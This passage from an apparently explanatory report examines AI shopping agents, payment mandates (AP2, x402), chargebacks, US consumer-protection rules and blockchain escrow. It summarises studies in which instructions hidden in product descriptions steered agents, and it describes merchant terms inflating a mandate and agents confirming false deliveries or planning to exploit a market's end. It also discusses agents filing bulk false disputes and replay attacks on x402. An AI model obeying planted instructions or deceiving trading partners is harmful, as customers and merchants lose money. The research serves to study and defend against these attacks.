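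*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, tested this in a simulation. The researchers wrote a simple verifier that checked a mandate's signature and expiry, which was their reading of what AP2 then required. They sent it valid mandates that had already been used, or that belonged to a different task or merchant, and it stopped none of them. They then added checks that the mandate fitted the agent, task and merchant, and had not been used before. This version stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

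The researchers had left out the checks that would have caught the reuse, which makes the result of zero less striking. They also did not test any company's live system. But if their reading of the specification was right, a company could have followed it and still charged a customer twice.

Version 0.2 added defences against reuse, but other gaps remain. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) modelled AP2, x402 and two other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of permitted steps that breaks a stated rule. It found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2. For example, AP2's software kit can check that a payment mandate belongs to the final order, but it skips this check if the developer doesn't supply the order's code. The kit could also treat two different merchants as the same when their records lacked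 an ID.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol. The protocol's record of a successful identity check need not include the merchant, the amount or the order, so the record alone can't prove what the customer approved. They stress that these are not demonstrated flaws in live systems, where other checks may catch the problem. A bank that receives a mandate as evidence should still ask which checks the companies ran.

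### Tests of deceived agents

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When the researchers hid instructions to the agent in one product's description, it ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted what the customer wanted. The mandates remained valid throughout. In ten further trials, a dishonest user tried to make the system reveal another customer's data and succeeded twice.

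This was a small test of one request on a model that is now old, and the customer still had to approve the cart before paying. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but that would not change what the signature proves, because the deception happened before anyone signed.

Customer approval doesn't always catch the problem either. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a customer asked for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant's product terms led the agent to draft a mandate that allowed up to $80, payable to anyone, and a faulty internal check let it through. The approval screen described the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout. The customer accepted, and the merchant charged $80. The purchase matched the signed mandate and broke only the original request, which the merchant's software was no longer checking. Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen reject any maximum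 above the customer's own limit.

Sellers can also influence an agent without planting commands. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, which varied prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text and found large, predictable shifts in what agents chose. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, includes sellers that invent awards, fabricate reviews or spread false warnings about rivals. Even with a complete log, a bank might struggle to tell pushy advertising from deception.

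Agents also choose badly when nobody is trying to fool them. In one of *Magentic Marketplace*'s restaurant scenarios, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 when agents saw 100 search results instead of three. A strange purchase is therefore poor evidence that someone tricked the agent.

Records of delivery become less reliable when agents make them. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents spent 30 days trading items drawn from eBay listings. They then copied each market and had one of five models run 20 of the agents for another week. The platform recorded a deal as complete when the buyer's and seller's agents both confirmed it.

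Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals reached that status even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. So in a real dispute, confirmation by two agents should count as much weaker evidence than a courier's photograph.

Signing the confirmation wouldn't solve this. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) concede that the signed receipt in their design for the company XDC AI identifies who reported that the seller had delivered, but does not prove that the seller did.

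Sellers can also abuse ratings. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every AI seller planned to exploit the market's approaching end, without any instruction to do so. This finding comes from probing the sellers for their intentions, not from counting completed frauds. Even so, a good rating may reveal little about how a seller will behave when it is about to leave the market.

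### Private life in the logs

The surest way to find out whether someone deceived an agent is to keep a full record of the conversation, the pages the agent read and each step it took. But that record can include private details. A parent looking for a child's laptop might mention a learning disability, a divorce or the week the house will be empty, and a merchant defending a $480 sale should not see any of that. AP2's original intent mandate already had a mild form of this problem, because the merchant received a plain-language account of what the customer wanted.

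Detailed logs are also a security risk. Lan and colleagues warn that valid mandates can leak through debugging logs, and that someone with access to those logs could reuse the mandates.

AP2 uses selective disclosure to limit what each company sees. Before the mandate is signed, software replaces each private item in it with a hash of that item and some random characters. The signature covers the hashes. Later, the agent reveals only the items that a particular company needs, and the company recomputes their hashes to confirm that they were in the signed mandate. If a customer permits three shops, the shop that makes the sale can verify that it was on the list, but it sees unreadable hashes in place of the other two names.

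This works well for the terms of an instruction. A bank could confirm the $500 limit without learning anything about the child. It does little to expose deception, because the planted text was on a web page, not in the mandate. To find that text, someone would have to check the agent's log, if it still exists. Aviv and colleagues list legal duties to delete data among 48 threats, because deletion can destroy evidence before a dispute begins.

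A provider could keep the log sealed, give a hash of it to an outside party at the time of purchase, and open only the part around a disputed payment. The hash would show that nobody had edited the log afterwards, but the customer and the bank would still have to trust the provider to have recorded events honestly.

### The unsuitable laptop, the hijack and the false denial

In case A, the mandates favour the merchant. The customer signed a $500 spending limit, and the agent paid $480 for a laptop on the approved list. If the customer also approved the final cart, AP2's dispute guide treats that signed cart as the key evidence, even though the agent picked the wrong item. The customer's best evidence is the original conversation, if it included a requirement that the agent left out of the mandate, but the agent provider probably holds the only full copy of that conversation.

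In case D, if the thief used a stolen card number, the customer can point out that no mandate exists for the purchase. If planted text made the agent pay, its signature is genuine. A list of permitted payees could have blocked the payment, which is more useful than proving the fraud afterwards. But if the customer allowed any payee, and the thief's fake shop offered an acceptable laptop for $480, the mandates would look the same as those for an honest sale, so the bank would need to see what the agent had read.

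Mandates are most useful in case E, where the customer keeps the laptop and denies authorising the purchase. A merchant with a cart signed by a key in the customer's phone, plus the courier's photograph, has a far stronger case than one with only a device record. The customer would have to argue that someone else unlocked the phone or that the screen was misleading. If the agent used the customer's own login, though, there may be no mandate, and the merchant would have to rely on the device record and the courier's photograph.

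A dishonest customer can also admit giving the instruction but claim that a web page tricked the agent. A valid mandate does not disprove that claim. The merchant would need the agent's log to do so, and AP2 provides no way for the merchant to get it.

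## Reversal: how chargebacks and error claims undo an agent's purchase

A customer who regrets an agent's purchase can first ask the shop for a refund. If the shop has promised to accept returns, nobody has to prove that anything went wrong. Under the CFPB's rules for credit card purchases, a merchant that accepts a return has seven business days to notify the card issuer, which then has three business days to credit the customer.

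If the shop refuses a refund, the customer can go to the bank. US law requires banks to investigate certain errors and correct the customer's account. Separately, the card network's rules let the bank recover the money from the merchant's side through a chargeback. The bank must meet its legal duties to the customer even if the chargeback fails. Utah's Credit Unions' *Card Disputes Outline* (2023) says that Visa's rules and deadlines don't change a bank's duties under Regulations E and Z, and that consumers will win much of the time.

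### How a chargeback moves the money

Suppose an agent orders a $480 laptop, and the customer tells the card issuer that it never came, but the merchant insists that it did. The issuer files the dispute under a reason code, which identifies the complaint, such as fraud or non-delivery, and affects what the merchant has to prove. For example, a courier's photograph is good evidence against a claim of non-delivery but doesn't help if the claim is that the merchant charged the card twice.

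On Mastercard, the dispute can then go through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time limit | Who is $480 short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The customer complains to the issuer | 120 days | The customer, if they have already paid |
| Provisional credit | The issuer credits the customer while it investigates | Set by law, not by Mastercard | The issuer |
| Chargeback | Mastercard credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, which collects from the merchant | None listed | The merchant |
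| Merchant's evidence | The merchant contests the claim, and Mastercard moves the money back to the acquirer | 45 days | The issuer |
| Second round, or pre-arbitration | The issuer rejects the evidence and presses its claim | 45 days to open, 30 to answer | The issuer, unless the merchant gives in |
| Ruling | Mastercard decides | 10 days to ask for a ruling | The loser, who also pays fees |

SeamlessChex's *Visa Chargeback Rules* gives the 120-day limit, and Elavon, an acquirer, gives the later limits. The payment firm payabl. explains which side holds the money, but lists only ten days for the merchant's side to answer in the second round. Merchants have to go by the date on the actual case.

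Visa cardholders also usually have 120 days to dispute a charge. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, says the limit can reach 540 days for some delayed deliveries. Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* says Visa merchants get 30 days to respond at each stage and ten days to seek a ruling.

Few small disputes are worth taking to a ruling. The loser of a Mastercard ruling pays $500 in fees, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*. A merchant fighting over a $480 laptop therefore needs slightly better than even odds of winning to justify the risk. For a $50 purchase, it needs about a 91% chance, so most merchants should give up by the second round, even when they are probably right.

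### The bank's legal duties

Credit card customers have the broader federal rights. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lets a customer dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The customer must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer has 30 days to acknowledge the letter and two complete billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the claim. Meanwhile, the customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report it as overdue.

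A separate right lets credit card customers raise most of the same claims against the issuer that they could bring against the merchant, including some about defective goods. This right has more conditions. The customer must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant, the purchase must usually exceed $50, and it must have taken place in the customer's state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an internet purchase took place. The claim can't exceed what the customer still owes for the purchase, so paying off the card ends the claim.

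Agents could easily take customers' purchases outside the billing-error rule without anyone noticing. The rule generally covers a purchase through a payment intermediary only if the customer borrows the exact purchase amount at the time of purchase. Suppose a customer uses a credit card to load $100 into an agent's wallet, and the agent later spends $30 on a data file that never arrives. The customer has no billing-error claim for the $30 because the credit card paid for the wallet balance, not the file.

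Debit cards come under Regulation E, whose list of errors includes unauthorised payments and incorrect amounts but not bad or missing goods. *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* (Benton, 2016) attributes this omission to the fact that people couldn't yet use debit cards to pay in shops when Congress passed the underlying law in 1978.

A bank must investigate a debit card error within ten business days, according to Benton's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (2025). It can take 45 calendar days if it first returns the money provisionally, or 90 for some payments, including point-of-sale debit purchases. If it has reason to believe that a payment was unauthorised, it may hold back up to $50. A customer who reports a $480 theft can therefore be without the full amount for two weeks,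 then without $50 until the bank decides. A credit card customer with the same complaint can leave the $480 off the next payment.

A customer's liability for debit card theft depends on how quickly they report it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits it to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that the card or code was stolen, and to $500 if they report it after that. If they leave a fraudulent payment on their statement unreported for more than 60 days, their liability for later thefts is unlimited.

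Suppose a planted web page tricks an agent into revealing a customer's debit card number, and the customer learns of this on Monday. The thief spends $480 on Tuesday and $700 on Friday. A customer who calls the bank by Wednesday owes at most $50. One who waits until the following Monday can owe $500. If the customer also ignores the statement and the thief takes another $900 after the 60-day reporting period ends, the total can reach $1,400. The bank can charge the customer for the $700 and $900 payments only if it shows that a prompt report would have prevented them.

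These figures assume that the stolen number counts as a stolen access device. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that for payments with no access device, the customer owes nothing for the first 60 days. Benton also notes that if the customer's account agreement includes the network's own limit, which is generally zero, the bank can't charge more than that.

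A credit card customer's legal liability for unauthorized charges is capped at $50, no matter how late they report them. If the thief used only the card number to buy something online, the customer owes nothing.

The 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, whether or not the customer reads it. Agents make statements harder to check, because they may buy from shops the customer has never heard of. An unfamiliar name used to be a good sign of fraud, but for a customer whose agent shops often, it may be an ordinary purchase.

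### The five laptop cases

| Case | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A: unsuitable laptop, $480 | No claim if the seller delivered what the agent ordered | No claim |
| B: overspend, $740 | Weak claim that the payment was unauthorised; possible claim if the customer refuses the laptop | Customer probably bears the full $740 |
| C: nothing arrives, $480 | Federal right to the money back | No federal right, but the network's rules may allow a chargeback |
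| D: theft, $480 | Nothing owed if a thief used the number online; a fair claim if the thief tricked the agent into paying | Capped loss if a thief used the number; uncertain if the thief tricked the agent |
| E: false denial, $480 | No right to the money, though the customer may get it if the evidence is poor | The same |

In case B, a credit card helps less than apparent authority might suggest. The CFPB treats exceeded authority nearly the same way in its comments on credit cards as in its comments on debit cards, and an issuer could apply the credit card comments to an agent that exceeded its $500 limit.

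The customer's better argument is that they never accepted the $740 laptop. Goodwin thinks the right to dispute unaccepted goods gives customers more room to back out of an agent's purchase. But the CFPB's example is a customer who refuses goods because they "did not comply with the contract", and this laptop is exactly the one the agent ordered. State law decides what counts as acceptance, but a customer who opens the box and sets up the laptop has probably accepted it.

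Case C is simpler because an issuer may not reject a credit card claim of non-delivery unless it investigates and finds that the seller delivered or sent the goods. If the purchase was a data file, however, the agent may have received it. The rule covers delivery to the consumer "or the consumer's designee", and the CFPB hasn't said whether software can be a designee.

Credit card customers are also better protected than debit card customers in case D. The CFPB's comments count a transaction as unauthorised use if someone "otherwise initiated" it through fraud, without obtaining the card. That wording fairly well describes a thief who plants text that makes an agent pay. The matching comment on debit cards covers only a thief who obtained the card or code. If the thief posed as a shop and sent nothing, the credit card customer can also claim non-delivery, as in case C, and avoid the question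 of who initiated the payment.

### The purchase that fits no reason code

In case A, the customer authorised the purchase and received the item ordered, but doesn't want it. The same is true of Goodwin's useless airline ticket. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* uses the ticket to argue that spending caps and lists of approved merchants don't show whether a purchase was any good.

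TinyFish reports that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides have a reason code specific to agents. The dispute file also has no field for the customer's mandate and no category for evidence of how the agent interpreted its instructions. According to Chargeflow, the payment processor Worldpay concluded in July 2026 that disputes over a misread instruction remained unsettled between the merchant, the issuer and the agent platform. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, similarly complains that Google's payment records don't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

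Visa is working on dispute rules for agents. Banks have told the company they expect calls from customers who say they asked for one product and got another, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*.

A new reason code for agent mistakes would charge the wrong company. The merchant in case A sold what it advertised to a buyer with a valid card. People who pick the wrong laptop themselves have no chargeback for it, and merchants would reasonably object to insuring an agent's judgement when they don't insure anyone else's. The agent provider could have chosen better, but a chargeback moves money only between the issuer's side and the merchant's. Until the card networks include providers in the procedure, the customer's realistic remedy in case A is the shop's returns policy.

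Customers can still dispute a card charge for missing goods or a stolen card number when an agent makes the purchase. But card disputes have never covered bad choices, and agents will make more of those without the customer checking first.

### "My agent did it"

Customers may be tempted to dispute an agent's purchase even when they have no valid claim. Goodwin warns merchants about "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute," in which a customer who dislikes what the agent chose tells the issuer that the goods weren't as agreed. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine likewise expects dissatisfied users of agents to turn to returns and chargebacks.

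Agents also give dishonest customers a new excuse, which is that the agent bought something without asking them. Merchants use device records to rebut claims that a stranger used the card, but those records may not help here, because the agent may have used the customer's own device and account. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

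Chargebacks911's *I Didn't Buy That, My AI Did* (2026) suggests that this claim may become a new category of chargeback. The company sells dispute services and benefits if merchants worry about this, but the problem is real.

However, "my agent did it" is a weak legal argument for reversing a payment. A customer who says it admits giving the agent access to the card, which is most of what the bank needs to refuse the claim. In case E, a merchant who can show that the customer kept the laptop, and so benefited from the payment, doesn't need evidence of the agent's instructions. The argument is more useful for a film, a data file or a hotel night, where the customer has nothing left to return and it is harder to prove who used the purchase.

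A customer willing to lie would do better to blame a stranger than to mention the agent. The customer in case B, who truthfully explains that the agent ignored a $500 limit, may lose $740, while someone who falsely claims never to have seen the charge has a decent chance of getting the money back. Banks could reduce this advantage by asking every customer whether an agent had access to the card, though they would still have to check the answer.

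The excuse can also work because a small claim isn't worth investigating. The CFPB lets an issuer credit the customer without investigating, and an employee's time may cost more than a $20 refund. If the issuer then files a chargeback, the merchant may also find that fighting it costs more than accepting the loss.

### The rules against false claims

Visa's main defence for merchants is Compelling Evidence 3.0, a rule that lets them answer a fraud claim by matching the disputed purchase to earlier ones the cardholder didn't dispute. Since April 2026, merchants have been able to send this evidence through Order Insight, a Visa service that shows banks the details of a purchase before a dispute begins. According to SeamlessChex, a successful defence also removes the case from the ratio Visa uses to monitor merchants.

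Matching a disputed purchase to an earlier one should work when a customer buys repeatedly from one shop. It will often fail for agents, which may use a new shop each time and leave weaker device records. Even a perfect match shows only that the same account made both purchases, not whether the customer told the agent to make the second one.

Records can also be deleted before a merchant needs them for a dispute. TinyFish says Visa's rules for agent purchases require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days. If that period starts at the purchase and a customer files on day 119, the merchant has 30 days to submit the confirmation but only one day to obtain it before the company may delete it. Customers can dispute some delayed deliveries for up to 540 days, and by then the confirmation may no longer exist.

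The issuer's legal deadline can pass before a dispute is decided. On Elavon's figures, a fully contested Mastercard dispute can take 130 days before Mastercard starts to consider its ruling, but the issuer must settle a credit card billing error with its customer within 90 days. After that, the issuer can't take back the credit, even if new evidence shows that the claim was false. Suppose the agent provider releases its log on day 100, and the log shows that the customer approved the laptop. The merchant may win the chargeback, but the customer keeps both the laptop and the $480, and the issuer bears the loss.

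Blocking a purchase beforehand avoids these problems. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025, refuses payments outside the limits set by the customer and records the attempts. This would prevent case B and make it harder for a customer in case E to claim that the agent had broken its limit, but it does not address case A.

### Claims and returns in bulk

Having to fill in forms and wait on the phone probably discourages many claims, both honest and dishonest. An agent could spare customers that effort by checking each statement, choosing the complaint most likely to succeed and writing to the bank. This would help a customer whose parcel never came.

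The rules do little to stop an agent from filing false claims for a customer, because they were written to make complaining easy. Customers can report undelivered goods to their credit card issuer without first contacting the merchant. The issuer may ask for a police report but can't automatically reject a claim for lack of one, and it can't demand a statement under penalty of perjury. Under Regulation E, someone else may report a theft on the customer's behalf, although the bank can ask for proof that the customer agreed. A bank could ask an agent for that proof too, but a dishonest customer would readily provide it.

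An agent could exploit chargebacks and error claims by disputing every charge under $20, expecting that nobody will contest them. If it filed 50 claims at $15 each and won 40, its owner would gain $600. The deadlines would also help the agent, since a bank with too many claims to investigate in time generally has to credit the customer.

A customer can make bulk returns without making a false statement. Someone who wants one laptop could have an agent order five at $480 each, compare them at home, and then have the agent arrange to return four. The customer gets $1,920 back, and the merchants may be left with four opened boxes and the shipping costs. People already do this with clothes. An agent would make it easier, and merchants would probably respond with shorter return periods or return fees, which would hurt the honest customer in case A.

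Some rules limit repeated disputes. Once a bank has properly investigated a claim, it generally has no duty to reopen it if the customer or their agent makes substantially the same claim again. The rule that stops issuers from closing accounts over disputes protects only customers who act in good faith. Visa also charges US issuers $5 for each excess dispute when their dispute rate is more than 150% of the regional average, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*. Disputes under $2.50 can also incur fees. These fees give banks a reason to notice a customer who files 50 claims in a month, but a fraudster who spreads the claims over several banks would be harder to spot.

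### How common disputes are

Visa (2026) says it processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, or roughly 5% growth a year. This is the number of disputes, not the share of payments disputed, so part of the increase may reflect more card payments. Visa published the figure when announcing six dispute tools that it sells.

American Banker's *Agentic AI will shake up charge-backs. What banks need to know* cites a forecast of 324 million chargebacks across all networks in 2028, up 24% from an implied total of about 261 million in 2025. The forecast comes from Datos Insights, which sells research to financial companies.

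Neither figure shows how many of these disputes were first-party fraud. Visa's announcement gives only a combined figure of "billions" in avoidable costs from fraudulent disputes and inefficiency. Any estimate of the share is uncertain, because a customer who lies about a stolen card uses the same reason code as one who tells the truth, and a merchant who loses a dispute may call it fraud when the customer had only forgotten the purchase. Banks can't reliably tell which claims are false either, or they would have rejected them.

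There appears to be no published data yet on whether customers dispute agent purchases more often than ordinary ones. American Banker reports an expectation that agent disputes will spike and then ease. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports Chargebacks911's view that the industry is launching agent payments without a way to handle the complaints. Both are predictions, and in September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, was still saying that people had taken up AI for shopping but not yet for paying, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026).

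Useful figures on disputes over agents' purchases will take a while. Someone who bought a laptop through ChatGPT Wallet on its first day, November 13, 2026, would ordinarily have until March 13, 2027 to dispute the purchase. The card networks can count disputes over purchases made with their agent tokens, but not over purchases an agent made through a customer's own login. The first published dispute rates may therefore leave out the purchases with the weakest records and understate how often agents' purchases are disputed.

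## Final settlement: agent payments that no one is obliged to reverse

A card network can take money back from the merchant's bank even when the merchant objects. With a stablecoin payment, there is usually no company that can do this. Once the blockchain has recorded the transfer, only the seller can send the money back. Such a payment has final settlement, which means the payment system itself gives nobody a right to reverse it.

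### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent uses x402 to buy a $30 file of market data. The purchase usually goes like this:

1. The agent's software asks the seller's server for the file.
2. The server answers with the web's "Payment Required" code, the price, the tokens it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move 30 USDC to that address. The authorisation has an expiry time and a one-time number, so nobody can use it to move the money twice.
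4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks the signature and the wallet's balance.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and the program that runs USDC moves the $30 to the seller.
7. The server sends the file and a confirmation of payment.

This is the fixed-price scheme, which x402's *Exact* recommends for file downloads and other purchases whose price is known in advance. Under another scheme, "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, measured for example by the length of an AI model's answer.

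According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, settlement takes about a second. Cloudflare explains that the facilitator never holds the money. The facilitator also can't redirect the payment, because changing the address would invalidate the signature.

Some sellers deliver before the payment settles so that the buyer doesn't have to wait, and they risk never being paid. If the seller waits for settlement, the buyer takes the risk instead. Li and colleagues, who designed A402, point out that the seller can then keep the money and withhold the result.

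According to Coinbase, a refund under both schemes is a new transfer that the seller has to sign. The same is true of the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival system from Stripe and Tempo Labs. MPP's *Refunds* tells sellers to send the money back directly. A seller that fails to deliver may still owe the buyer a refund under contract law, but the buyer would have to find the seller and enforce the claim.

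The standard x402 software protects buyers when a seller's server fails by accident, because it normally settles a payment only if the server has produced a successful response. But the seller runs that software, so a dishonest seller can return an empty file or change the program to collect the money and return nothing.

The buyer also has limited proof of the purchase. The signed authorisation covers the address and the amount but not the item, so the blockchain shows that the agent paid the seller $30 but not what for. Coinbase lists an optional extension that adds signed receipts of what the parties agreed.

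### Tests in which payment and delivery came apart

Two research groups tested how reliably x402 matches payments to deliveries. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the official software kits and a live AI service. For *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent more than 25,000 payment requests, mostly on their own test systems, and also tried four public services that used test money.

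| Test | Deliveries | Payments settled | Who lost | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simultaneous requests to an AI service, with too small an allowance to cover them | 50 | 4 | Seller | Ling, Chen and colleagues |
| 50 requests in a second to the same service, which could settle only 10 a second | 50 | 5 | Seller | Ling, Chen and colleagues |
| 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment, in the worst round | 248 | 1 | Seller | Li, Wang and Wang |
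| 1,000 unpaid requests for a page that a web server had stored after an earlier sale | 1,000 | 0 | Seller | Li, Wang and Wang |
| An outsider copied a payment and submitted it before the facilitator did | 0 | 1 | Buyer | Li, Wang and Wang |

The sums were tiny. In the first test, the AI service delivered answers worth 4.7 cents but collected only a tenth of a cent. Both tests of that service also used the "upto" scheme, which Ling, Chen and colleagues found in less than 1% of listed services.

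The common fixed-price scheme did better. In a test that sent 20 copies of a payment at once through Coinbase's facilitator, the seller delivered twice for one payment in 3 of 50 rounds. In another test, a payment for one item unlocked a different item at the same price in all 100 trials, though the seller still received the right amount.

These losses don't appear on the blockchain, because the extra deliveries happened on the sellers' servers. On Base, Ling, Chen and colleagues found a settlement failure rate of about 0.02% and no authorisation that had moved money twice.

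Sellers can also lose money even when every payment settles. AI models often do hidden reasoning, which uses the seller's computing power but doesn't appear in the answer. Ling, Chen and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can be fair to honest buyers and also protect the seller. If hidden reasoning can make the same answer up to 25 times as expensive to produce, any price must either overcharge an honest buyer at least fivefold or let an attacker use at least five times as much computing as it pays for. A price set at five times the lowest cost limits both errors to a factor of five, the square root of 25.

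Most of the other problems have ordinary fixes. In Li, Wang and Wang's tests, duplicate deliveries stopped when the server recorded each payment's identity before delivering. Configuring web servers not to store paid pages stopped the free copies. Sellers can also wait for settlement before they deliver, which protects them but makes the buyer pay first.

Paying first is riskier if the agent is easily led to a bad seller. Li, Wang and Wang added one seller with a specially written description to each of 12 categories in a simulated directory. Three AI models chose that seller between 69% and 72% of the time. When each category had five fake sellers, the models chose one of them 60% of the time. No one lost money in this experiment, and neither group measured how often real x402 sellers take payment and deliver nothing.

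### Will agents give up card protection to save money?

Some people expect agents to move purchases away from cards. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents choose a way to pay by price.
2. Payments with final settlement are cheaper than card payments.
3. The price doesn't include the value of being able to get the money back.
4. Agents will therefore give up card protection, and their principals won't notice.

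There is little direct evidence for the first step. In the ABxLab experiment, prices strongly affected which product an agent chose, but choosing a payment method is a different decision. An x402 agent does choose among payment options, but only those the seller lists. It also needs the right kind of money, so an agent with a card token and no crypto wallet can't take a stablecoin discount.

The second step is right for very small purchases. According to Shopify's *Commerce Payments Protocol*, a transaction on Base typically costs less than one cent. For a $480 laptop, though, the merchant pays the card fee, so the agent saves nothing unless the merchant offers a discount. Adding protection also costs money. Mohammadkhani and colleagues use a 1.5% fee in an example of their refundable payment system, which would come to $7.20 on the laptop.

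An agent could weigh the value of protection when choosing how to pay. Suppose a shop charges $480 by card or $470 in stablecoin, and the customer could always recover a card payment if nothing arrived. Paying in stablecoin saves $10 but puts $470 at risk, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of non-delivery is below about 2.1%. A developer could easily program this rule, but estimating that chance for an unfamiliar shop is hard, especially since a fraudulent shop can afford to offer the biggest discount.

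Many machine payments are so small that they hardly need protection. Nobody would spend time disputing one cent, and an agent can stop using a seller after one bad answer. Paying in small amounts partly replaces the chargeback, because the agent can leave a seller before losing much. This fails if the agent can't recognise a bad answer, since 10,000 worthless answers at a cent each cost $100. It also doesn't protect a single large purchase, such as a laptop.

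Whether the principal notices a change of payment method depends mostly on the agent provider. ChatGPT Wallet shows the selected card before each purchase, while an agent that buys in the customer's absence could make the change without showing anyone. Agents that use x402 may still be able to pay by card. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the launch of the x402 Foundation in July, with 40 members, it said the protocol would support payment types from cards to stablecoins.

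The argument is therefore strongest for tiny payments, where customers have the least to lose, and much weaker for ordinary shopping. If a customer loses protection on a laptop purchase, the cause seems more likely to be a merchant's discount or a provider's change to a default setting than the agent's search for a cheaper way to pay.

### Escrow on a blockchain

Several projects are trying to make stablecoin payments reversible by holding the money in escrow until the seller has done its part.

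Coinbase and Shopify launched the Commerce Payments Protocol in 2025. Suppose a customer's agent uses it to buy a $480 laptop. The agent signs the terms, and the $480 moves into a program on the blockchain. An operator, such as a payment company or a shopping platform, then manages the payment. When the shop is ready to ship, the operator "captures" the money, or releases it to the shop. If the shop has run out of laptops, the operator cancels the payment and the $480 goes back to the customer.

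The operator can't change the price or send the money to a different seller. It also can't hold the money indefinitely, because the buyer can reclaim it if the operator has done nothing by an agreed deadline. But the operator decides when to release the money to the seller, and the buyer can't stop it from doing so even if the seller never ships.

Base's *Refund a Payment* explains that captured funds have left the escrow, so the operator or someone else must supply the tokens for any refund. The program limits the size and timing of a refund but doesn't force anyone to pay it.

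In May 2026, x402's maintainers accepted authCapture, a specification that brings this system to x402. The developer A1igator (2026) proposed it in *Add authCapture scheme specification* on behalf of x402r, a project that also offers refund periods and arbiters for disputes.

During the review, one maintainer asked who would decide on refunds and where the money would come from if the seller had already received it. A1igator replied that a marketplace could guarantee refunds, or a merchant could pay them from its own funds or a deposit. The maintainer thought it would be simpler to keep the money in escrow until the complaint period ended. A1igator agreed this would be better for buyers, but said merchants with few refunds would have to wait longer for their money.

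They also disagreed about who the operator should be. The maintainer suggested the facilitator, so that a buyer could tell from the payment request how to claim a refund. A1igator objected that this would require too much trust in the facilitator and would stop buyers and sellers from choosing their own arbiters.

Sellers were slow to get ready-made tools for authCapture. In the summer of 2026, x402's *Payment Schemes* and *CdpPaymentScheme*, which covers Coinbase's developer kit, still listed only the fixed-price, "upto" and "batch-settlement" schemes. With batch settlement, an agent deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request. When x402 announced the scheme, it promised buyers defined refund and withdrawal rights, but a seller that delivers rubbish can still cash the vouchers it holds.

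### Deadlines and challenges

With escrow, the buyer could get both the laptop and the $480 if the shop ships just as the buyer's right to reclaim the money begins. The Agentic Settlement Protocol (ASP), designed by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, prevents this with three deadlines.

Suppose a shop reserves the laptop until 5:00 pm. ASP could let the buyer reclaim the money from 4:59 and require the shop to commit to the sale by 4:54. The five-minute gap gives the operator time to capture the payment and the blockchain time to confirm it. Formally, the commitment deadline plus this safety margin must come before the escrow expires, and the escrow must expire before the reservation ends. If the operator is late anyway, it owes the shop the money.

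ASP also gives the buyer time to challenge a payment after capture. Its examples are 24 hours for shipped goods and 72 hours for services such as a repair at the customer's home. For work whose quality is a matter of opinion, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

The 24-hour period is poorly suited to case C, in which the seller takes $480 and sends nothing. The shop's system reports that it has shipped the laptop, and the operator captures the payment. If the 24 hours start then, they will probably end before the customer has reason to worry about the parcel. By default, the customer still has at least 30 days to ask for a refund, but the shop's own system calculates the amount. A card customer usually has 120 days and can complain to a bank that doesn't work for the shop.

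ASP is more convincing on where refunds come from. The operator can delay paying new or risky sellers and keep part of their sales in reserve. If a seller's money runs out, the operator pays from its own pool. Acquirers use much the same safeguards with risky merchants.

### Tying payment to the service

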